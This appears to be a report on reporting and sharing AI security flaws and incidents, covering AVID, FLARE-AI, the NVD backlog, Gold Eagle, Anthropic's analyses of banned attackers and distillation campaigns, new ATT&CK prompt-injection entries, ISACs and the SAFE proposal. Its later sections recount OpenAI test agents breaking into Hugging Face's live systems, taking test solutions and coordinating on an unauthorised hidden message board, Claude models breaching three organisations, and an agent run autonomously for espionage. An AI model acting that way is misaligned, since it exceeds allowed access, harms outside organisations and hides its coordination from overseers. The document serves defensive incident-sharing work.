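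The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts reports of flaws in any AI system, including unfair or unreliable behaviour that wouldn't qualify for a CVE identifier. Longpre and colleagues found that its form has only six required questions and that it publishes the reports it receives, but that it has no process for passing them on to other organisations. Its main weakness is its small size, which Krawczyk and colleagues reported. A team that looks up its own model will probably find nothing, but that is very little evidence that the model is safe.

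In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues proposed FLARE-AI, a system for reporting flaws that doesn't keep a database. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 questions on one of OpenAI's to 53 on MITRE ATLAS's. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects the competitors' models. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may therefore have to fill in five different forms, and could easily stop after one.

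With FLARE-AI, that person would fill in one form. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. The form directs people with such material to the proper authorities. Everyone else gets further questions that depend on their earlier answers, with six required and up to 30 in all. FLARE-AI then produces a report that software can read. The reporter can keep it private or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases, including AVID.

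Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Security researchers also tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before, and their complaints led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options. This is good evidence that people can use the form, but not that they will report more flaws or that developers will fix them sooner. The paper leaves both questions to future work. Several organisations have promised to accept the reports, but developers can still ignore reports they accept.

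FLARE-AI would help most with flaws that affect many models, because one submission could reach every developer involved. But more people would then have a working attack before anyone had fixed the flaw. FLARE-AI also doesn't assign identifiers, so five developers could give the same jailbreak five different names. A company that uses their models wouldn't learn about it unless one of them published it. AVID could publish such reports under a common name, but it would need far more contributors and staff than it appears to have.

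### The backlog of 2026

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, can't keep up even with ordinary software flaws. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) quotes NIST's figure that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST added details to about 42,000 records in 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*. But "our backlog keeps increasing too," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April 2026, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

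NIST once aimed to analyse every record, but now adds details only to those that meet certain criteria. The Hacker News (2026) reports that unprocessed records from before March 2026 go into a category called "Not Scheduled", unless the flaw is in CISA's catalogue. According to The Record, NIST admitted that the criteria may miss some serious flaws, though anyone can email to ask it to look at a particular record. An obscure AI tool could therefore have a serious flaw with a public identifier but no NVD product list for scanners to use.

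NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has already given one. EchoLeak's two scores differed, which showed that its severity was open to dispute. Under the new rule, customers would normally see only Microsoft's score. Microsoft rated the flaw as more severe than NIST did, but some companies will be less strict about their own products.

AI probably explains little of the original backlog, though it could make the next one much worse. NIST's processing problems were public by early 2024, and its 263% figure covers flaws found by any method. But AI models have become good at finding flaws in code, and in August 2026 CISA's acting director spoke of AI systems finding them at unprecedented speed and volume, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. There seems to be no public count of AI-discovered flaws that would show how much they add to the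 backlog.

Attackers can act on a new record quickly. Langflow published an advisory about another serious flaw, CVE-2026-33017, on 16 March 2026. VPN Central's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours* reports that the first attempt to exploit it reached decoy servers run by the security company Sysdig about 20 hours later. No exploit code was public at the time, so the attackers apparently built their own from the advisory. For the 2025 Langflow flaw, CISA's confirmation came 28 days after the record. The two delays aren't directly comparable, because Sysdig timed a first attempt and CISA's date only shows when it listed the flaw. One case also can't establish a typical delay. Still, a team that waits for the CISA catalogue will sometimes act weeks late. Sunkavally's advice to restrict network access to Langflow works without any warning, and he cites a count of more than 500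 Langflow servers that were open to the internet in April 2025.

### Gold Eagle

The US government set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to handle the large number of software flaws that AI is expected to discover. President Trump ordered its creation in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced its launch on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it together, and companies take part voluntarily. According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, the clearinghouse collects AI-generated reports, ranks them and sends selected ones to VINCE. VINCE is a platform at Carnegie Mellon University where researchers and software makers have coordinated fixes since 2020.

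Sorting reports should help, because three companies that point similar AI models at the same popular program will probably report many of the same flaws. The program's developers would rather receive one confirmed report than three unconfirmed ones. Gold Eagle doesn't replace the older channels, and CISA tells people with conventional reports to keep using VINCE directly.

Gold Eagle handles flaws found by AI, most of which are not in AI systems. It could handle a report about Langflow if an AI model had discovered the problem, because the fault was in ordinary code. Nothing published so far suggests that it has a way to handle a jailbreak that works 5% of the time. By late July, the government hadn't explained how companies could join, how it would prioritize flaws, or what legal protection companies would have when they shared information. Gold Eagle's own security also matters a great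 deal, because a store of unfixed flaws in important software would be a valuable target for spies and criminals.

Finding and sorting vulnerabilities faster also doesn't speed up the later steps. Langflow's developers had a fix in their code 11 days after Horizon3's first report, but customers then waited more than twice as long for a version they could install.

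## Model developers' reports on attackers

A vulnerability record describes a flaw but usually doesn't identify the people who exploit it. When an attack involves a commercial AI model, the company that runs the model often has the most information about the attackers. It can see their prompts, payment methods, and network addresses, and whether hundreds of other accounts are sending nearly the same requests.

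According to MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), an entry in its ATT&CK catalogue, the hacking group Kimsuky has used language models to identify think tanks and experts to target with phishing emails. A targeted think tank would see only the phishing email. MITRE warns that detection is difficult because much of the activity is invisible to the target.

Developers publish some of what they find. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders used AI as a tool against other targets, so the paper provides little information about attacks on AI systems, but it shows how a developer's investigators work and how far outsiders can rely on their reports.

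### From banned accounts to data

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. For each account, the team summarized the activity and matched the attacker's techniques to entries in ATT&CK. For example, if someone asked Claude to write a password-stealing program and then hide it from antivirus software, the account would get one entry for developing malware and another for obfuscating files.

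The team chose the 832 accounts from those Anthropic had banned because it had enough detail about them to identify the attackers' techniques. The sample therefore probably overrepresents attackers who made many requests or explained their plans.

| What the attackers used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Obfuscating files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
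| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and sub-techniques. That is about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques, so an observation seems to mean that one account used one technique, however often. El lado del mal's *Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, mistakenly describes the total as 13,873 offensive techniques.

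The analysis, published in June 2026, used version 18 of ATT&CK, which was already out of date. The largest category was Defense Evasion (ways of avoiding detection), which 84.4% of the accounts used. MITRE had split that category into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April, so a security team that organises its work by the current version can't look the figure up directly.

### Technique counts and danger

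Analysts often treat an attacker who uses many techniques as more dangerous than one who uses few. Guru and colleagues tested this assumption with a risk score from 0 to 100 that adds up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any component makes the total zero. Anthropic adds them instead because it wants to notice cases such as a beginner who, while experimenting with a coding assistant, accidentally produces a program that can spread from computer to computer. With invented scores of 0 for intent, 8 for the model's contribution and 7 for impact, multiplying gives 0 and adding gives 15. The drawback is that an account can score highly without having harmed anyone, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

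The number of techniques an attacker used had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared). Technique counts were also a poor guide to skill, since the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's summary.

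One example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the attacker behind a spying campaign that it disrupted in November 2025. GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and got the maximum risk score of 100. But it used 30 techniques, while dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security-testing tools and let it run them. The agent chose its next steps based on what it found, and the human operator gave only strategic direction.

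The evidence for the general claim is weaker than the example suggests. Guru and colleagues compared technique counts with a score that Anthropic designed, not with money stolen or networks damaged. They also found that moving between computers inside a network was the best marker of a high-risk account, but their scoring gives such activities a high weight, which may account for part of that result.

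The way Anthropic found the accounts could also hide a real correlation between how many techniques attackers use and how dangerous they are. If its safeguards catch people who try either many techniques or one very dangerous thing, but miss people who do a little of something minor, the caught accounts with few techniques would look unusually dangerous. The correlation would then be weaker than among attackers in general. The claim is still believable, because a simple count treats writing a phishing email and taking over a company's servers as equal.

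Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They say better detection may have contributed. The median number of techniques stayed at 16 and the most common techniques barely changed, so most of the rise must have come from something else, such as what the model contributed to each attack. The figures also don't support the report's claim that the number of attackers grew, because a share can rise while the total falls.

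### Copying a model through its interface

Developers are better placed to observe model extraction than any other attack on AI systems, because it takes place entirely through their own services. They worry most about distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's better model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic objects when competitors distill Claude in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use in China.

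Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Synchronised accounts, shared payment methods, and request data traced to particular researchers |
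| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use and vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and the use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces worked solutions for another model to learn from. In other requests, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding answers that score well.

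A single request might look harmless. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, as an ordinary customer might. The request becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations targeting the same narrow skill arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Limits on individual accounts wouldn't do much to stop the copying. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account, so an alert set at 1,000 exchanges would miss the average account. The companies bought access from resellers that replace each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers.

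Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A coordinated switch across many accounts is good evidence that somebody was directing them, although an ordinary customer might also switch to a new model quickly.

Anthropic attributes all three campaigns "with high confidence" and says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. It relies on sensible types of evidence, but it published none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. Data that identifies a researcher shows who probably used an account. The volume and repetition of the requests suggest that the company was collecting training data, but neither type of evidence shows how much the resulting model improved.

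Anthropic also argues that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it reports no experiment that measures this. DeepSeek accounted for 150,000 of the exchanges, less than 1% of the total. That many well-chosen examples could be useful in training, but they are weak evidence about the company's overall progress.

Google's threat intelligence group had published a report with "distillation" in its title 11 days earlier. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* shows that MITRE cites this report in new ATT&CK entries, but those entries cover attackers who use AI for research and writing.

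### AI techniques in ATT&CK

MITRE added several AI-related entries to ATT&CK in 2026, but only some of them concern attacks on AI systems. SCYTHE, a security company, links the April additions to attackers' use of AI tools. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, on a training site for security students, lists prompt injection as part of the October release. 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, an article on a Japanese security news site, that the October release also included data theft through AI agents.

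| Release | Entry | What the attacker does | Is an AI system the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Query Public AI Services | Researches victims with a chatbot | No |
| April | Generate Content | Makes text, images, audio or video for a deception, with or without AI | No |
| April | Invisible Unicode characters | Hides code or instructions in text that looks blank | Sometimes, if the hidden text is a prompt injection |
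| October | Direct Prompt Injection | Gives a model hostile instructions as its user | Yes |
| October | Indirect Prompt Injection | Plants instructions in material that a model will read | Yes |
| October | Data theft through AI agents | Gets information out by way of an agent | Yes, if the agent belongs to the victim |

ATLAS already had entries for prompt injection, but the October entries should help security teams that organise their alerts by ATT&CK and rarely open ATLAS. A team investigating a leak from an email assistant can now record the hidden instructions and the stolen password in the same catalogue. Rees counts nine additions in October, and none seems to cover model extraction, so a developer would still need another catalogue to classify the campaigns against Claude.

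The additions also don't seem to fill the gap that concerns Guru and colleagues, who want ATT&CK to include categories for what set GTG-1002 apart, such as an agent that links the stages of an attack and changes its plan without human help. ATT&CK is the more natural place for these categories because GTG-1002 used an AI system against ordinary networks, although El lado del mal objects that ATLAS already exists and should evolve instead.

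A category for autonomous attacks would help developers more than victims. Anthropic can see an agent choosing its next step, but the victim sees a login and some copied files, which could look much the same if a person had typed the commands. MITRE can also describe an attacker's use of AI in its records of whole campaigns, such as the one it added in October on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

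### Using the reports as evidence

Developers' reports describe real attackers, whereas many ATLAS case studies and bug bounty records come from researchers. But each developer sees only its own customers. An attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer, and one who evades Anthropic's safeguards is missing from its sample. The 6.5% figure for movement inside networks is therefore a share of selected accounts that Anthropic caught, which makes it weak evidence about attackers in general.

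Guru and colleagues report that all 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK categories, but the team was looking for techniques it could map to ATT&CK. Version 18 of ATT&CK also lacked the prompt injection entries that MITRE added in October. Guru and colleagues do not report how often two people coding the same summary would choose the same techniques.

The reports also give a security team little that it can load into its tools. They do not list hostile addresses or file hashes, because Anthropic shares technical indicators privately with other companies and governments. An ordinary team can use the general pattern they describe. *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* (Beckwith, 2026) argues that AI attacks require defenders to watch for behaviour as well as traditional indicators. A company that sells access to its own model could do this by searching for groups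 of accounts that share a payment card, send requests at the same times and concentrate on one skill.

Anthropic has an interest in how readers interpret its findings, because the three companies it accuses are its competitors and it uses the accusations to support US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which it already favoured. In the other report, Guru and colleagues describe growing danger alongside the safeguards Anthropic has built against it. These interests don't make the findings false, and a company that wanted only good publicity might not admit that spies had used its product to break into governments. But the counts of accounts and exchanges are more trustworthy than the conclusions about national policy.

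Developers have good reasons to withhold detail. Prompts can contain private information about victims, and a banned customer may turn out to be innocent. Guru and colleagues removed details that could identify the people behind the accounts. Publishing a reseller's addresses could lead other companies to block its unrelated customers, while the copying continued from new accounts. Describing the safeguards in detail would also help attackers avoid them. For example, Anthropic mentioned shared payment methods as a clue to DeepSeek's campaign, so anyone planning another can now use separate ones.

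These reasons don't rule out confidential checks. Anthropic could let outside researchers recode a sample of the account summaries, with names removed, and publish how often they agreed with its team. Anthropic's results also appear in the annual data breach report from Verizon, the US telecoms company, but Anthropic supplied the analysis, so the report doesn't independently confirm them.

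## Incident sharing between organisations

Anthropic shares its technical indicators privately with companies and governments it chooses. A hospital or a water company rarely has such contacts, so it usually relies on an ISAC, which collects threat intelligence from organisations in one industry and shares it among them. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes ISACs as central hubs for sectors such as water, finance and healthcare.

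If hidden instructions in a referral letter make a hospital's AI assistant send patient notes to a stranger, the hospital can report the attack to the healthcare ISAC. Analysts there can remove the hospital's name, ask whether other members have seen anything similar, and send all members the stranger's address and the wording of the instructions. Another hospital could search its own letters that afternoon. IT-ISAC, the centre for technology companies, argues in its post *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that an ISAC should also look at all the threats its members face and tell them which to deal with first.

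The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes this voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. The law may require the hospital to tell a regulator about the lost notes, but usually doesn't require it to tell other hospitals how the attack worked.

### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

The hospital's lawyers might advise it to say nothing, because patients who sue could use its report as evidence that it knew the assistant was unsafe. If the hospital tells a government agency, a journalist might also obtain the report through a freedom of information request.

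Antitrust law is a worry because ISAC members are often competitors. If five banks discuss a weakness in one supplier's chatbot and all drop the supplier the following week, the supplier could accuse them of an illegal boycott. A company may also fear for its reputation, particularly if it is the only one in its industry to admit a problem.

Customer confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to sharing evidence of attacks on AI systems than to sharing evidence of ordinary malware, because the evidence is often a private conversation. Somebody has to remove a patient's diagnosis or a client's bank details before sharing the record, and may also remove something the analysts need.

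The US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to address some of these fears. News reports often call it "CISA 2015" because it shares its initials with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Of 2015 Lapses* lists its main protections. Companies that follow the Act's rules and share in good faith are protected from liability. The Act also exempts the sharing from antitrust law, exempts what the government receives from freedom of information requests, and restricts how regulators can use that information. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, adds that companies retain attorney-client privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential.

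These protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The stranger's address in the hospital example is clearly an indicator. A long record of a company's own agent misbehaving, with no outside attacker, fits those terms less clearly, and a cautious lawyer might not rely on the Act to share it. The Act also can't protect a company's reputation.

### The 2015 Act's short extensions

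Congress authorised the Act for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it until the end of January 2026, let it lapse briefly again, and then renewed it until 30 September 2026. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), Congress extended it again that September in a stopgap budget. The Act now expires on 11 December 2026.

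The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a legal definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep this provision. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) names banks and utilities among the industries pressing for it. But the Senate hadn't started debating its own version, because a July vote to begin had failed. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has also held up a long renewal because he wants it to address concerns about free speech.

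The evidence that companies need the Act is mixed. Brown credits it with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that attacked US telephone networks. But the autumn 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. The lapse is a weak test of what would happen if the Act ended for good, because companies could reasonably expect Congress to revive it. The February renewal did apply retroactively to the original expiry date.

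Short extensions of the Act may harm new projects more than existing ones. A bank that has shared indicators for years can continue through a brief lapse, but its lawyers may hesitate to approve a new arrangement for sharing AI incidents if the Act is due to expire in a few weeks. Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, also depends on the Act's protections.

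### The planned AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an ISAC for AI security, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. The news site Cybersecurity Dive points out that this would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

On 3 February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen said a draft memo on the plan was still circulating among government departments. He gave no launch date. He said the government wanted to avoid duplicating private groups' existing work, and to design the centre well enough that industry wouldn't feel the need to create a parallel one later.

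There seems to be no public sign of progress on the AI-ISAC since then. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House had left CISA out of its new AI task force. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators. The omission is also a poor sign for the AI-ISAC, because CISA is the part of DHS that works most closely with existing ISACs.

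The IT-ISAC argues that the government doesn't need a new centre. It regards AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and points out that nobody has created an ISAC just for phishing. Its members already discuss AI threats in a technical committee and in special interest groups, and the ISACs exchange intelligence through a national council. The government can send any intelligence it has about AI threats through these channels today.

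This argument is good for attacks that use AI, because a hospital's ISAC can handle an AI-written phishing email like any other, but it is weaker for attacks on AI systems. A jailbreak can affect a bank, a hospital and a water company on the same day if all three use the same model, and only the model's developer may be able to fix it. Sector ISACs would have to pass the warning among themselves and find the right person at the developer. The IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members. Even so, a group for AI developers inside an existing ISAC might solve much of the problem at a lower cost.

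In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for creating an "AI threat fusion center" that would bring together government and AI developers. Her main example is the dispute over two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take them down because of what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared set of facts and had to invent the rules during the crisis.

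Hersman is mostly concerned about misuse, especially help with biological weapons. In that field, government and industry have no established way of sharing information, and much of the intelligence is secret. A centre for sharing it would probably need a small membership with security clearances. The hospital in the earlier example needs a quick warning that it can forward to its technicians, so one centre might struggle to serve both purposes.

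### ANCHOR-CI

Companies and officials also need somewhere to discuss weaknesses that don't fit into a list of indicators. From 2006 they could do this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). DHS dismantled it in 2025 and replaced it in mid-2026 with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

*CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of ANCHOR-CI council, which cover individual sectors, problems that affect several sectors, industries outside the traditional sectors, and particular regions. AI developers could plausibly have a council of the third type, although Edwards doesn't mention a plan for one. DHS has authorised ANCHOR-CI for two years and can extend it.

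The new system lacks the liability protections that CIPAC gave its participants. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that executives had relied on those protections to discuss incidents without antitrust or regulatory risk. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, wants the government to address the legal risks that keep companies from sharing information.

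The 2015 Act may not fill this gap. A company could use it to share a hostile network address. It might have less protection if an executive told a meeting that the company had given an AI assistant access to the payroll system without testing it, even though that admission could be more useful to the other companies than the address.

The White House seems to recognise the problem. On 12 November its AI task force discussed how to get infrastructure companies to describe attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents.

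### MITRE's incident-sharing database

MITRE accepts confidential reports of AI incidents through its AI Incident Sharing initiative. It started the initiative in 2024 as part of Secure AI, a project that also helps to expand ATLAS. An organisation uses a web form to describe what happened, and MITRE shares an anonymised version with trusted members. Organisations that submit incidents are considered for membership, which gives them a reason to contribute.

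A security team may not have time to answer the form's 53 questions during an attack. The confidentiality that encourages companies to report also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how many incidents the database contains or how quickly members learn about them.

### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Unlike FLARE-AI, which only passes reports on, SAFE would also analyse incidents, look for recurring failures and recommend defences. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, hosts the discussion of the draft. According to its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped to write the draft.

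Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report any incident in which an AI system got into another organisation's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses. An attack would have to be reported even if the agent mistook the live system for a simulation.

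They would also have to keep the evidence, including prompts, the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it had. The draft sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers if there is credible evidence that their data was exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
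| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it |
| 90 days | Report on progress in fixing the problem |

SAFE could turn the reports into tests, detection rules and recommended settings that other companies could load into their own tools. An ordinary security team would find these more useful than a written account of another company's mistake.

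The draft recommends independent governance, with no single company or part of the industry controlling the findings. Government agencies could take part, but only as observers. The alliance hasn't yet said who would appoint SAFE's leaders or what would happen to a member that missed a deadline, which are basic choices for any such system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons from nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, includes enforcement and the handling of reports among the seven features that define a reporting system.

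OpenAI and Anthropic don't belong to the alliance, as Cybersecurity Dive points out, although their models caused the incidents that prompted the proposal. Without them, a reporting system could still collect reports from affected companies, but it would lack the agents' own records.

### The comparison with aviation

SAFE's designers compare it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots confidentially report mistakes to NASA. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the reporting system in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He once clipped the corner of restricted airspace because another radio call drowned out part of the controller's instruction to remain clear, and he thought he had been cleared to enter. Nothing bad happened, but another pilot could easily mishear the same words in heavier traffic.

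Accascina reported his mistake because NASA protected his identity and had no power to punish him. Prompt reporting also gave him limited immunity from the aviation regulator. SAFE's members would run it themselves, so it has no outside body like NASA, and it has no legal protection for companies that report. TinyFish's unsigned newsletter *flight recorders without immunity* warns that lawyers suing a company could demand the evidence it had kept for SAFE.

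The comparison also mixes up flight recorders, which mainly help accident investigators, with NASA's reporting system, which relies on what people choose to tell it. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder. Accascina gave NASA an account of a misheard instruction, whereas a SAFE member might have to preserve everything its agent did. That record would help analysts, but keeping it would expose companies to a larger legal risk than pilots take, with less protection.

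The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in November 2026, is closer to accident investigation. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to establish the causes of major incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board couldn't regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. Because of its focus on major incidents, it would probably see few near misses.

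Accascina also worries that SAFE's lessons would stay among its members. Pilots everywhere can read NASA's anonymised reports and safety bulletins. He suggests SAFE keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default. This would matter most to small companies and developers of open models, who may never join the alliance.

SAFE's backers are more optimistic. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and people wanted to share. But Nvidia helped write the proposal, and companies can easily support a draft that doesn't bind them yet. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and there seems to be no public evidence that anyone has adopted it since.

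### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that they got into Hugging Face's live systems and took test solutions from a database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI's security team contacted it.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The last column lists reasonable responses, not what companies did.

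| Date in 2026 | What happened | What another organisation could do |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, unless Hugging Face warned it privately |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | Replace its Hugging Face access keys and look for similar activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible | Once OpenAI made this public, check the records of its own agent tests |
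| 26 August | OpenAI and the research organisations METR and Redwood published reports | Look for the same behaviour among its own agents and design tests for it |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it happened, which is quick. But until OpenAI identified its agents, a defender could easily have assumed that the attacker was a criminal or a foreign government, and a developer had little reason to suspect its own tests.

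An ordinary ISAC might have shortened that delay. If Hugging Face had sent the attacker's network addresses to the main AI developers on 13 July, OpenAI might have recognised its own activity before 20 July. This would have required only a list of addresses and somebody at OpenAI to check it. The 2015 Act, which protects such sharing, was in force at the time, so a lack of legal protection can't explain the delay.

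The reports of 26 August were more useful for preventing another attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. A company that runs many agents could therefore look for unexpected communication between them, whatever network addresses they use. However, the reports came out six weeks after the attack.

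Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that closed AI models had blocked essential forensic work in Hugging Face's investigation and that an open model helped to contain the attack. Nvidia promotes open models through the alliance, so it has a reason to emphasise this point. Other security teams can still act on it by checking, before an emergency, whether their AI tools will analyse an attacker's code.

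SAFE's deadlines would have brought some of this information out sooner. If OpenAI had been a member and the reporting period had started on 20 July, its confidential report would have been due on 24 July and a preliminary public report on 19 August. The technical report appeared a week after the public deadline, although an earlier public statement might have met the requirement. The confidential report would have helped most, because SAFE could have used it to warn other developers a month before the full findings came out. Hugging Face is a SAFE member and could have reported the attack itself, but it couldn't have supplied the agents' messages to one another.

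### What near misses might have added

A channel for sharing near misses would have been most valuable before 11 July. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that an agent's failed attempt to get past a boundary never makes the news, even though other companies running similar agents need to know about it. CVE records rarely cover such attempts.

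For example, a developer might notice that an agent in a hacking test tried to reach a real company's website and that a firewall stopped it. Another developer who read a report of this could check its own firewall before its next test. If a report described several agents leaving messages for one another, that developer could look for a hidden message board while only a few of its own agents were using it.

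Real breaches also happened before the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A quick warning about the earliest case could have given OpenAI up to three months to check whether its own tests could reach real companies. OpenAI might not have acted on it, since developers may assume that another company's mistake couldn't happen to them.

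Companies also can't report an event that nobody has noticed. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. SAFE's deadlines would do little in those cases unless members also had to search their own test records. A company that found a near miss would then have to report it without legal protection, when it could probably have kept the event secret.

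## How a security team uses a feed

A company has to take several steps before a warning about an attack on an AI system can help it prevent one. Large companies usually give this work to a security operations centre, the team that watches their systems for attacks and responds to alerts.

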